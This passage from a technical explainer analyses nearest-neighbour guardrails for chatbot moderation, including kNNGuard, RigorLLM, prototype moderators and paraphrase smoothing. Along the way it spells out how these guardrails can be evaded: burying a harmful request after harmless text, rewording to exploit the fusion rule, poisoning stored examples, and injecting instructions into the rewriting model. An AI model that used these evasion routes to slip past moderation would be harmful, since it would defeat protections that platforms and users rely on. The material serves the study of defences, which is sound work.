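| Fourclass (two features) | 453 of 662 | 100% | 75.0% | 0.090 | 0.278 |

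Pruning the stored examples increased the change needed to alter a prediction on all nine datasets, by factors of 1.2 to 4.7. It matched Wang and colleagues' algorithm on four datasets and beat it on five. Adding attacked copies of the stored examples made the single-nearest-neighbour classifier less robust on eight of the nine datasets, probably because many copies were among examples with the other label.

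The largest gain, on the diabetes records, is less impressive than it looks. A pruning distance of 0.5 left 370 of these records and the same accuracy of 66.0%, and a vote among three neighbours then gave every patient the same label. The 379 records left at 0.3 probably almost all had the same label too. The measure counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so a classifier that gives nearly everyone the same label scores well. On three other datasets, a distance of 0.5 reduced accuracy to between 48% and 57%. A moderation platform that prunes at too large a distance could flag almost everything or almost nothing, depending on which label is more common in its collection.

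Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, proved that pruning works in the limit despite the concern about stability. As the collection grows, a neighbour vote on the pruned examples approaches the highest astuteness that any classifier can reach at a radius just below r. The result requires k to become a vanishing share of the collection, and it holds even for k = 1. On a noisy version of Halfmoon, the astuteness of a pruned single-neighbour vote levelled off at about 0.8 as the researchers added examples.

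Wang and colleagues aimed for the most accurate classifier, which may be quite different from the most astute one. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example in which the more likely label alternates between strips so narrow that every point is within distance r of both kinds. The most accurate classifier follows the strips, so its astuteness is zero, while a classifier that gives every point the same label has an astuteness of 0.5. If harmless and harmful questions about poisons alternate like this in the embedding space, the most robust policy is to treat them all alike, and pruning will move a platform towards it. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much the platform minds blocking the harmless questions.

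### Generating embeddings for harmful categories

When building RigorLLM, Yuan and colleagues worried more about gaps in their stored examples than about contradictions. For 11 of the harmful categories, they had an average of only 30 instructions each. They generated artificial embeddings with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a point towards better solutions while adding random noise, so that different runs end in different places.

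They first define an energy, which is low for a text x that satisfies their constraints well:

E(x) = −Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(x).

Each fᵢ scores one constraint, and λᵢ sets its weight. Texts with lower energy are more probable, in proportion to exp(−E(x)). Starting from an initial x, each step applies

x ← x − h∇E(x) + ε,

where h is the step size, ∇E(x) the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and ε Gaussian noise. The procedure repeats this for a fixed number of steps, following a schedule for the amount of noise, and produces a fixed number of samples for each harmful category.

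Ordinary text cannot change by such small steps, so Yuan and colleagues use a "soft sequence", in which every position holds a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, so a position might be 60% "steal" and 40% "take". The encoder takes these probabilities as input instead of definite tokens.

The similarity term adds up the cosine similarities between the new embedding and those of all the collected examples y₁ to yₙ in the category:

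f_sim(x) = Σⱼ cos(e(x), e(yⱼ)).

The fluency term keeps the sequence close to plausible language. At each position t, it compares the token probabilities with those that a language model, Llama 2, predicts from the preceding positions:

f_flu(x) = −Σₜ CE(p(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), softmax(xₜ)).

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the second distribution gives little probability to the tokens that the first one favours.

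Yuan and colleagues never turn the generated sequences into readable text. A neighbour vote needs only an embedding and a label, and each sample's label is the category it was generated for. Decoding would require choosing one word at every position, such as "steal" or "take", and the resulting sentence could have a different embedding. But without text, moderators cannot check whether a sample is really harmful. They also have no example to look up when a generated embedding contributes to a verdict, which removes part of the method's practical appeal for the platform.

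### Whether generated embeddings cover new disguises

The similarity term favours the middle of a category, not its gaps. If u is the new embedding and uⱼ the collected ones, all scaled to length one, the term equals

Σⱼ u·uⱼ = u·(Σⱼ uⱼ),

which is largest when u points in the average direction of the collected examples. Take a category with just two examples, whose embeddings are at right angles. A copy of either one scores 1 + 0 = 1, while a point halfway between them scores 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. The procedure therefore pulls samples towards the halfway point, even if no real message has an embedding there. The noise and the fluency term spread the samples out again, but neither steers them towards places where disguised messages are likely to be.

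These samples should help with a rewording that falls between known threats, since it will have more harmful neighbours. They are less likely to help when someone presents a harmful request as academic research, because that framing moves the embedding towards harmless examples. Samples could end up in that area by chance, but then they would also surround genuine questions from researchers. The energy has no term that keeps samples away from harmless examples, so generating more samples could raise the false-positive rate.

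Yuan and colleagues report that AUPRC rose with the number of embeddings generated per category, which suggests that the extra detections outweighed any extra false alarms. AUPRC depends on harmless messages as well as harmful ones, and their jailbreak test contained only harmful prompts, so the improvement must come from ordinary moderation data and is little evidence about disguised messages. On both kinds of data, they also tested RigorLLM without its neighbour vote, safe suffix, rewritten inputs or LlamaGuard, but they did not test removing only the generated embeddings.

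A platform could check how well its stored examples cover disguised messages by measuring the distance from each new disguised message to the nearest stored harmful example, before and after adding the generated embeddings. If the largest distances hardly change, the new embeddings mostly fall in regions the collection already covered. The platform would also need to repeat the measurement with harmless messages, because if those distances shrink just as much, the added embeddings have not made it easier to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

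### How many false entries a vote can absorb

In a poisoning attack, someone adds, changes or removes stored examples so that the classifier makes mistakes later. Users could poison a moderation collection by reporting harmless posts in an organised campaign, or by appealing until a moderator marks a harmful post as acceptable. If software selects new examples from recent uploads, as it does for some of TikTok's seeds, an attacker can also try to influence the selection by uploading many similar videos.

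A majority vote limits the damage because each false entry can replace at most one correct vote. Suppose k = 11 and a threat has nine harmful neighbours and two harmless ones. If an attacker gets a false "harmless" entry stored close to the threat, it displaces the most distant neighbour, which in the worst case is harmful, and the count becomes eight to three. After three such entries the count is six to five and the platform still flags the threat. After a fourth it is five to six, and the platform no longer flags it.

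Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, state this as a theorem. If the leading label has s₁ votes and the runner-up s₂, the verdict cannot change as long as the number of false entries is at most

⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The formula allows one more entry in some cases if the leading label wins ties. It covers changed and removed examples too. Deleting a harmful neighbour lets the next nearest example into the vote, and that example may be harmless.

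With k = 5, two false entries cannot overturn a unanimous vote, but one can overturn a vote of three to two. One false entry can also overturn the result when k = 1 or when a system flags a video for its similarity to the closest seed. The guarantee does not hold for inverse-distance weights, because the theorem assumes equal votes. A false entry 0.01 from the threat would have a weight of 100, enough to outvote 19 harmful neighbours at a distance of 0.2.

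Disguise and poisoning can also be combined, and an attacker who does both needs less of each. If rewording a threat changes its neighbours' vote from nine against two to seven against four, the vote can withstand only one false entry instead of three.

### Certified results

Jia and colleagues turn the count into a "certified accuracy", the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and will still label correctly after any attack that uses up to a given number of false entries. They tested this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with k = 5,000, which equals the number of training images in each CIFAR-10 class. Even a unanimous vote among 5,000 neighbours can withstand only about 2,500 false entries. A smaller k gave better accuracy without an attack, but the certified accuracy fell faster as the number of false entries grew.

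The neighbour vote had higher certified accuracy than two other certified defences, which train many classifiers on different parts of the data and combine their votes. This was partly because one false example can corrupt several of those classifiers but only one neighbour. When there were many false examples, a variant in which every example within a fixed radius votes did even better. With 1,000 false examples among the digits, the variant's certified accuracy was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than those of the two other defences.

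When a platform wants to protect many messages at once, the radius vote also makes it easier to work out how many verdicts an attacker could change with a given number of false entries, because removing an example from the radius does not bring in a more distant one. An attacker with three false entries, for example, might be able to change the verdict on either of two messages but not both. Counting messages jointly raised the certified accuracy on the digits by 15.1%, again with 1,000 false entries.

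Jia and colleagues also tested backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants examples containing a trigger, here a white square in the corner of each image, and later adds the same trigger to an input. The certified accuracy was about the same as for ordinary poisoning, because the square alone rarely changed a clean classifier's prediction. This result may not hold for text, because adding a phrase to a short message might change its embedding much more.

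*RAB* (2020) defends against backdoors differently, by training many classifiers on slightly altered copies of the data. On triggered inputs that had fooled an ordinary model, it was right about 40% of the time for digits and CIFAR-10, and a little over 30% of the time for Imagenette. These are measured accuracies, and the guaranteed ones cannot be higher. The measured accuracies aren't comparable with Jia and colleagues' figures, which include inputs on which no attack had succeeded.

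Cleaning or enlarging the collection can invalidate the certificate for a neighbour vote, because the certificate assumes that one false entry affects one vote. With RigorLLM's method, one false example in a category of 30 slightly shifts the category's average direction, which can shift every embedding the platform generates from it. Adversarial pruning will delete a lone false entry among correct ones, but three false "harmless" entries next to two isolated threats would cause it to delete the threats. A platform that prunes entries or generates embeddings would need to certify the whole procedure or check new entries before either step.

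The certificate also assumes that the encoder is sound. When Jia and colleagues replaced simple image features with CLIP embeddings, the certified accuracy of the neighbour vote on CIFAR-10 with 500 false entries rose by 43.0%. But this result holds only if nobody had tampered with the 400 million pairs of images and text used to train CLIP. For this reason, the researchers avoided pre-trained encoders in their main tests and used features calculated by a fixed formula.

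## Neighbour votes over a language model's hidden activations

A chatbot's guardrail can also work without a separate encoder, because a language model already turns each prompt into vectors, called activations. Each layer computes one for every token. RigorLLM takes its embeddings from the activations of LlamaGuard, which is fine-tuned for moderation. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses an ordinary language model, unchanged.

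### What activations reveal about harm

In the language models behind most chatbots, the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt.

In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But*, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to detect harmful requests from Mistral-7B's last-token activations. They used a collection of harmful and harmless requests, about half of them written as jailbreaks. The network recognised 87% of the harmful test prompts, compared with 56% for LlamaGuard, and both correctly passed 99% of ordinary exam questions. The network had the advantage of training on similar prompts. But Mistral itself recognised 84% of the harmful prompts when asked directly whether each was unsafe, even though it normally gave unsafe answers to about half of them. A model's activations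 can therefore contain signs of harm that don't stop it from answering.

A designer using activations can also put an instruction before the prompt. In kNNGuard, the model is instructed to judge whether the prompt is on topic, so the last activation may reflect that judgement as well as the subject. The security company Mindgard, which developed the system with Lancaster University, describes this step as optional in *kNNGuard* (2026). Mindgard argues that it is hard to distinguish an innocent programming question from a similarly worded malicious request using sentence embeddings.

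### How kNNGuard scores a prompt

kNNGuard starts with 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. The formulas and settings here follow *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, which restates the design. The language model reads each stored prompt, and the system keeps the last-token activation from nine evenly spaced layers. Deep kNN had also looked for neighbours in several layers of a network.

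The system then standardises the activations, because a few numbers with a very wide range could otherwise dominate every comparison. For an activation h, it calculates

h̃ = (h − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ hold the mean and standard deviation of each number across the 100 stored examples. It does this separately for each layer and scales the result to length one. A new prompt goes through the same steps with the same μ and σ. If q is its scaled vector and zᵢ that of a stored example, their cosine distance is

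dᵢ = 1 − zᵢ·q.

In each layer l, the 13 nearest examples vote, with weights of 1/dᵢ:

sₗ = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 for a rejected example and 0 for an allowed one. For vectors of length one, cosine distance is half the square of Euclidean distance, so these weights fall with the square of the Euclidean distance. As in the earlier example with squared distances, this gives very close neighbours extra power to outvote the rest.

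Layers that separate the two classes better get more weight. The system measures separation by the Fisher ratio,

Jₗ = ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / (v₀ + v₁),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average standardised activations of the rejected and allowed examples, and v₁ and v₀ are the average squared distances of the examples from their own class average. The layer weights αₗ and the activation score are

αₗ = exp(Jₗ) / Σ exp(Jⱼ) and s_act = Σ αₗ sₗ,

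with both sums running over the nine layers. These weights are fairly even in practice unless one layer separates the classes very well. With equal numbers in each class, a layer where the difference between classes accounts for a share f of the total variance has J = 2f/(1 − f). A layer with f = 30% therefore gets only 1.9 times the weight of one with f = 10%.

A second branch runs the same kind of vote on embeddings from a small public encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which reads the prompt without the instruction. To combine the two scores, kNNGuard treats the distance of each from 0.5 as its confidence:

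c_act = |s_act − 0.5| and c_emb = |s_emb − 0.5|.

If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, the more confident branch decides alone. Otherwise, the fused score is

(c_act·s_act + c_emb·s_emb) / (c_act + c_emb).

Suppose the activation score is 0.80 and the embedding score is 0.25. Their confidences are 0.30 and 0.25, and the fused score is 0.55. If a rewording lowers the embedding score to 0.05, its confidence rises to 0.45 and the fused score drops to 0.05, even though the activation score is still 0.80. An attacker can thus override the activations by rewording a message so that its neighbours in the embedding space are allowed examples. The encoder is public, so the attacker can test rewordings privately, but would have to guess to some extent without the 100 stored prompts.

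### Results in six domains

Mindgard reports tests on code instructions, code outputs, medical prompts, general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection (text containing instructions meant to hijack the model that reads it). The error column is the sum of the false-positive rate and the share of prompts the guardrail missed among those it should have rejected. A guardrail that rejects everything or guesses at random scores 100%.

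| Guardrail | Average F1 | Sum of error rates | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 455 ms |

kNNGuard's average hides a large difference between topic and safety. Its F1 was 99.1% on code instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts, with false-positive rates of at most 0.9%. If the overall figure of 87.4% gives all six domains equal weight, the other three averaged only about 76.9%. Their error rates must then have added up to around 50%, for example 20% false alarms and 30% misses. On a test set that is half harmful, rejecting every prompt would already give an F1 of 67%.

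The rows in the table also cover different domains. Safety Guard's 79.2% comes only from the safety tests, so it is fairer to compare it with kNNGuard's 76.9% than with its 87.4%. If both figures cover the same three domains, Safety Guard, the fine-tuned model, was slightly more accurate, and kNNGuard's advantage was speed. Mindgard reports that kNNGuard balanced false alarms and successful attacks most consistently in these domains, while each rival did well on one and badly on the other.

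Updating the system is also quick. Building the collection of 100 examples took 7.95 seconds, and building one of 13,854 prompts took just under seven minutes. Fine-tuning the same language model took almost seven hours.

Neither Abdelfattah and colleagues' abstract nor Mindgard's account of the tests mentions an adaptive attack. The jailbreak results therefore show how kNNGuard handles prompts written to get past safeguards in general, but give little idea of how it would handle an attacker who knew its neighbour vote and fusion rule.

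*SALLIE* (2026), another guardrail that compares activations with stored examples, missed 20% to 39% of text jailbreaks, depending on the language model that supplied the activations. Its false-positive rate on text was between 0.2% and 6%. It also screens images, and it missed none of the image jailbreaks with Phi-3.5 but all of them with SmolVLM2. A platform that takes activations from whichever model already runs its chatbot may therefore get a poor encoder.

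### Why long texts cause problems

In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Niccolò Ronchetti tested the system on texts of different lengths, using activations from two models with about four billion parameters each. The stored examples all had at most 256 tokens. On harmful-content prompts of that length, the activation branch had an average AUROC of 0.742. This fell to 0.682 for texts of 257 to 1,000 tokens and 0.554 for longer ones, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing. The fused score fell less, from 0.778 to 0.721, because the embedding branch declined much less.

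Ronchetti attributes the failures to three causes. The most general is that last-token activations shift as a text gets longer. The system standardises them with the mean and standard deviation of short prompts, so a long text's activations can be far from all the stored examples, whatever the text is about.

The evidence for this shift comes from a second test, in which the guardrail had to detect answers that a source passage didn't support. For one model, the average activation of acceptable short prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.840 to the average of the stored acceptable examples, compared with 0.179 for medium prompts and 0.255 for long ones. Accuracy kept falling with length but similarity didn't, so the shift can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. The short stored examples also came from only one of the benchmark's six sources, so some of the shift may reflect differences in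 subject or format.

The second cause is that MiniLM cuts off its input after 256 tokens. In the test of unsupported answers, each prompt began with the source passage, so every long prompt lost both its question and its answer. The cut-off mattered less for harmful content, because the opening of a long harmful prompt was usually enough to identify it.

The third cause is dilution. As with ordinary embeddings, a single harmful sentence may have little effect on the single vector that represents a long text.

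Trained classifiers also have trouble with long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes, small classifiers trained on activations, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs generalised poorly from short to long inputs. New designs handled the change in length, but the probes also needed varied training data to work well across other changes, including adaptive attempts to defeat them. Pairing probes with a language model prompted to classify the same inputs gave the best accuracy with little computation. The work informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini.

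### Repairing the vote for long texts

Ronchetti tried several repairs that require no training. One replaced half of the stored short prompts with long ones. Another kept two collections, one of short prompts and one of long prompts, and sent every text above 256 tokens to the long-prompt collection. Each collection had 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples, with its own standardisation and layer weights. The last two rows of the table show the two-collection repair with further changes. All figures are AUROC on harmful-content prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, averaged over the two models.

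| Repair | Activation branch | Embedding branch | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| One collection, half short and half long | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate short and long collections | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate collections, encoder that reads the full text | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Separate collections, full-text encoder, pooling over windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

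The mixed collection did almost as well as separate ones on long texts, but it lowered the fused score on short prompts from 0.810 to 0.791 for one model and from 0.746 to 0.700 for the other. Separate collections left short prompts unaffected and added no delay.

Part of the improvement probably has little to do with length. The embedding branch's score rose from 0.785 to 0.894 with long examples, even though MiniLM still read at most 256 tokens of any text. Long harmful prompts may resemble one another in subject or format, which would make the new examples more relevant as well as longer.

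Pooling over windows addresses dilution. The activation branch reads the activation at every 256th token and runs a separate vote for each. The embedding branch cuts the text into overlapping pieces of about 256 tokens and embeds each one. Each branch then averages its two highest scores. This raised the activation branch from 0.722 to 0.828, a larger gain than from any other single change after the stored examples had been matched for length.

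Even so, neither the activation branch nor the fused score ever beat the embedding branch on these texts. The same encoder did no better than chance at detecting unsupported answers, while the activations reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on short prompts. Activations seem to help when the decision depends on how parts of a text fit together. The audit gives little reason to prefer them to ordinary embeddings for recognising harmful subjects in long texts.

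### Harmful text inside a long harmless text

The long texts in the audit were ordinary benchmark prompts that nobody had lengthened to evade detection. Their harmful content also ran from beginning to end. When Ronchetti scored the first, middle and final 256 tokens separately, each part gave an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.88. The audit therefore didn't test a short harmful passage buried in harmless text, and its repairs may work much less well on such text.

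The arrangement with the best fused score, 0.886, has an obvious weakness because its encoder still reads only the first 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words of English. If a recipe of that length precedes a harmful request, the embedding branch receives only the recipe and will probably find allowed neighbours. Its score could then be close to zero, and the fusion rule would let it override a less confident activation branch. An attacker can also choose which collection a message is compared with, since adding a few harmless sentences to a 250-token message moves it to the long examples.

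A full-text encoder with pooling closes the gap for the embedding branch, although its fused score on the audit's texts was lower. In the activation branch, the windows are not fully separate. The activation at token 1,024 reflects all 1,024 tokens up to that point, so harmless text before a threat can still dilute it. Harmless text after the threat can't affect earlier activations, so pooling should help more when the threat comes near the start.

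Averaging the two highest scores can also hide a short harmful passage. If one window scores 0.9 and all the others 0.1, the average is 0.5, which is close to many thresholds. Taking only the highest score would give 0.9 but cause more false alarms. A text of 6,400 tokens has 25 windows, and if each harmless window had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold, 40% of harmless texts of that length would be flagged. In the audit, averaging two scores worked slightly better than taking the highest (0.828 against 0.815 for the activation branch), but taking the highest could easily work better when only one window contains harm.

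### Distance to class averages

A guardrail can also compare activations without counting individual neighbours. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?*, introduced the Latent Prototype Moderator, which stores the average activation of safe prompts and that of unsafe ones and labels a new prompt by the closer average. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

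D(h, m) = √[(h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)],

where m is a class average and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much the activations vary in each direction and how their numbers vary together. A difference counts for less in a direction where activations vary widely anyway.

In a two-dimensional example, the standard deviation is 4 in the first dimension, which might reflect a prompt's length, and 1 in the second. The unsafe average is at (0, 0), the safe average is at (4, 2), and a long harmful prompt is at (4, 0). The prompt's Euclidean distance is 4 from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe one, so a Euclidean rule would let it through. Its Mahalanobis distance is 4/4 = 1 from the unsafe average and 2/1 = 2 from the safe one, so the moderator flags it. Mahalanobis distance discounts length only if the examples used to estimate Σ vary in length.

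A later version, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, combines several layers and learns a weight for each. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the effect of both choices. The table shows the average F1 over eight collections of prompts.

| Distance and layers | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, last layer | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Euclidean, several layers | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
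| Mahalanobis, last layer | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

For comparison, the fine-tuned guardrail WildGuard scored 88.9 and Llama Guard 3 scored 79.6. Changing the distance measure helped more than the extra layers did in all four models. kNNGuard's standardisation adjusts for how much each number varies, but not for how the numbers vary together.

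Some of these F1 scores are hard to interpret. The WildJailbreak test set has 2,000 harmful jailbreaks and only 210 harmless prompts, so flagging everything would score 95.0. The moderator scored 94.7 with Llama 3 8B, so it could have detected anywhere from 90% to 99% of the jailbreaks, depending on how many harmless prompts it flagged. On seven collections of ordinary questions and tasks, however, it correctly passed 99% of prompts on average.

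The moderator needs more examples than kNNGuard to perform at its best. Its average F1 was between 79 and 86 with 100 training prompts, depending on the language model, and between 87 and 90 with the full training set. One reason is that 100 examples can vary in at most 99 directions, while the activations have thousands of dimensions, so most of Σ has to come from a statistical assumption. The moderator and kNNGuard were tested differently, so these scores don't show which is better with few examples.

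The choice of examples also affects detection. With Llama 3 8B, examples from the varied WildGuardMix collection gave an F1 of 99.6 on HarmBench, while examples from ToxicChat, which consists of real questions to a chatbot, gave 76.5. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so these scores correspond to detection rates of 99% and 62%. Averages also seem to obscure subtle kinds of harm. In WildGuardMix, the moderator misclassified 24% of prompts about stereotypes and discrimination with all four language models, but no prompts about violence.

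The two methods leave different openings for an attacker. In a neighbour vote, an embedding that moves very close to one allowed example can flip the verdict, particularly with inverse-distance weights. One odd example has little effect on a class average. If both classes share the same Σ, the boundary between them in each layer is flat, and the robustness radius of a harmful activation h in that layer is exactly

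[D(h, m₀)² − D(h, m₁)²] / (2‖Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)‖),

where m₁ is the unsafe average and m₀ the safe one. In the two-dimensional example, this gives (4 − 1)/4.03, or about 0.74. But a flat boundary also means that the shortest way across it points in the same direction for every harmful message. An attacker who finds a phrase that moves activations that way may be able to reuse it on many requests, whereas the best direction against a neighbour vote depends on which examples lie nearby.

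## Averaging neighbour probabilities over rewritten inputs

A phrase that moves a message away from the stored threats works only while it stays in the message. RigorLLM therefore also classifies copies of the message that it has rewritten itself and averages the results, so the attacker's exact wording determines only part of the score. How much this helps depends on what the rewriting model drops and keeps.

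### RigorLLM's averaging step

A language model writes m paraphrases and summaries of the message with its safe suffix, which makes m + 1 copies including the original, s₀ to sₘ. The neighbour vote gives each copy a list of probabilities, one for each harmful category and one for the harmless category. Equation 7 in the paper by Yuan and colleagues combines these lists:

p_knn(s) = (1/m) Σ q_knn(sᵢ), with i running from 0 to m.

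The sum has m + 1 terms, but the formula divides it by m. Suppose m = 3, and the probabilities of harm are 0.2 for the original input and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the rewritten ones. Their mean is 2.6/4 = 0.65, but the printed formula gives 2.6/3 ≈ 0.87. If all four probabilities were 1, it would give about 1.33, which is too large to be a probability. *AMAuT* (2025) averages an audio classifier's predictions over the original and A altered copies, and divides by A + 1.

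The divisor may be a misprint, but anyone who builds the system from the paper should correct it. The formula for averaging LlamaGuard's scores has the same divisor, so with three rewritten inputs every combined score is a third too high. A threshold of 0.5 is then equivalent to 0.375 on the true mean. The error doesn't change how messages rank by score as long as m is the same for all of them.

### When an average beats a single score

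Each copy's score can be treated as the correct score plus an error. If the errors of n copies each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their sum has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With four copies, the variance of the averaged error is 0.25σ² if the errors are uncorrelated but 0.85σ² if ρ = 0.8. The typical size of the error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by half in the first case and by only 8% in the second. More copies would hardly help when ρ = 0.8, because the variance cannot fall below 0.8σ².

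Neighbour votes on the copies are likely to be highly correlated, because the copies all come from one message, pass through one encoder and are compared with the same stored examples. In *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, Kimura (2024) expects high correlations whenever a single model evaluates every copy. In Kimura's simulations, removing one copy left the average no worse 38% of the time at a correlation of 0.33, and 49% of the time at 0.99.

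Averaging also can't remove an error that all the copies share. If falsely claiming a research purpose lowers every copy's score by 0.4, it lowers the mean by 0.4 too.

Kimura proves that the squared error of the mean score is never larger than the average squared error of the individual scores. The mean can still be less accurate than the original message's score. Suppose a harmful message, whose correct score is 1, scores 0.9 and its three rewritten inputs score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean of the four scores is 0.525, with a squared error of 0.226. This is below their average squared error of 0.278, as the theorem requires, but above the original's squared error of 0.01.

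*Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) gives a formula that compares the average with the original prediction, for one altered copy and two possible labels. In terms of error rates, averaging reduces the squared error only if the share of inputs on which the two predictions disagree is more than twice the amount by which the copy's error rate exceeds the original's. If a classifier mislabels 10% of original messages and 15% of rewritten ones, the two predictions have to differ on more than 10% of messages. Predictions on rewritten messages therefore need to be nearly as accurate as those on the originals, with errors on different messages.

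### Rewriting that keeps the disguise

The scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 could come from a threat followed by an adversarial string. The string moves the original input away from the stored threats, so it scores only 0.2. The rewriting model removes the string, so the three rewritten copies are close to the stored threats and score higher. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would miss the threat using the original score alone, but would catch it using the mean of 0.65.

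Now suppose the attacker presents the threat as research for a novel. A rewriting model told to preserve the meaning will keep that framing, and the four scores might be 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.25, so the message passes even though the model followed its instructions.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how many copies lose the disguise. If a copy scores 0.2 with the disguise and 0.9 without it, the mean over the original input and its three rewrites is 0.375 when one copy loses the disguise and 0.55 when two do. To reach a threshold between those means, at least two of the three rewrites must lose the disguise.

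Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* that even meaningless strings often survive paraphrasing in some form. They had the language model Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 harmful requests, each with a string from GCG, an attack that searches for characters that make a model comply. Vicuna dropped the string in 17 paraphrases and turned it into a readable instruction in the other 83, such as to use a particular output format (25 cases), write code (23) or adopt a certain tone (17). In one example, gibberish after a request about identity theft became a request to explain the crime humorously through mathematics.

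A neighbour vote may still work here, because the paraphrase names the crime and its embedding may be closer to the stored threats than the gibberish was. But the rewriting model has disguised the request in a new way, which may also move the embedding. RigorLLM's rewriting model also has to process the safe suffix, an optimised string that it might reinterpret in the same way.

Ji and colleagues used rewriting to protect a chatbot directly. Their system, SemanticSmooth, has the chatbot answer several rewritten versions of a prompt. A second model classifies each answer as a refusal or not, and the system returns a random answer from the majority group. The table shows how often attacks based on 50 harmful requests succeeded on Vicuna. PAIR uses a language model to disguise requests in readable text, while AutoDAN does so with a genetic algorithm. The last two columns show results for adaptive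 attacks on the defended chatbot.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 20% | 36% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 66% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 46% |
| Vote over a learned mix | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% |
| Vote over copies with random characters replaced | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% |

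The vote over paraphrases did slightly worse than a single paraphrase in three of the five columns. The differences are only a few requests, and the two defences may have used different prompts to generate paraphrases, but one would expect this result from highly correlated copies. Most of the protection seems to come from changing the text at all, not from voting.

Summaries worked better, probably because they leave more out. In one example, the summary left out a fictional world where crime was legal, but it still began by addressing "a character in a fictional story". The learned mix uses a small network to choose among seven kinds of rewriting for each prompt. The network chose summaries and reformatting more often for attacks, and spelling corrections and changes of tense more often for ordinary prompts. Even this version let through more than a third of the adaptive PAIR attacks and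 two fifths of the AutoDAN attacks.

### Rewriting that changes the harm

A language model can also make a harmful text sound harmless in a paraphrase meant to preserve its meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example from tests of guardrails that score chatbot replies from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The original text demanded that people with mental disabilities be shut away from society. The paraphrase recommended separating them for their own protection and scored 0.87, up from 0.26 for the original.

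Rewriting can also add harm. A sentence requiring people to return to "their respective national jurisdictions" became one telling them to "go back to their own country", and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02.

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guardrails on paraphrased replies. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the replies that a guardrail had confidently classified as unsafe, but for fewer than 1% of those it had confidently classified as safe. Some of the high figures probably come from small groups of replies, but the results still suggest that rewriting is more likely to hide harm than to create a false alarm. For a moderation platform, missing harm is the worse error.

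A second model could check whether each rewritten input kept its meaning, but such checks are unreliable. Pinneri and Louizos used one such model, and only 64% of the sentence pairs it judged equivalent had been rated very similar by people. Accepting only the model's most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but it then recognised fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs.

Summaries are particularly risky because they drop details. Without a defence, Vicuna met 46.8% of the requirements in a set of ordinary instructions, but it met only 29.1% when Ji and colleagues had it vote over summaries. If a long recipe includes one sentence about poisoning a guest, a summary may leave that sentence out.

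An attacker can also manipulate the rewriting model. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that defences with an auxiliary language model may have to protect that model too. For example, a message could tell the model to write about gardening instead of paraphrasing. The model might also refuse to rewrite an obvious threat. If the original scores 0.9 and three polite refusals score 0.05 each, the mean is 0.26 and the threat passes. A designer can prevent this by treating a refusal as a sign of harm, or at least leaving it out of the average.

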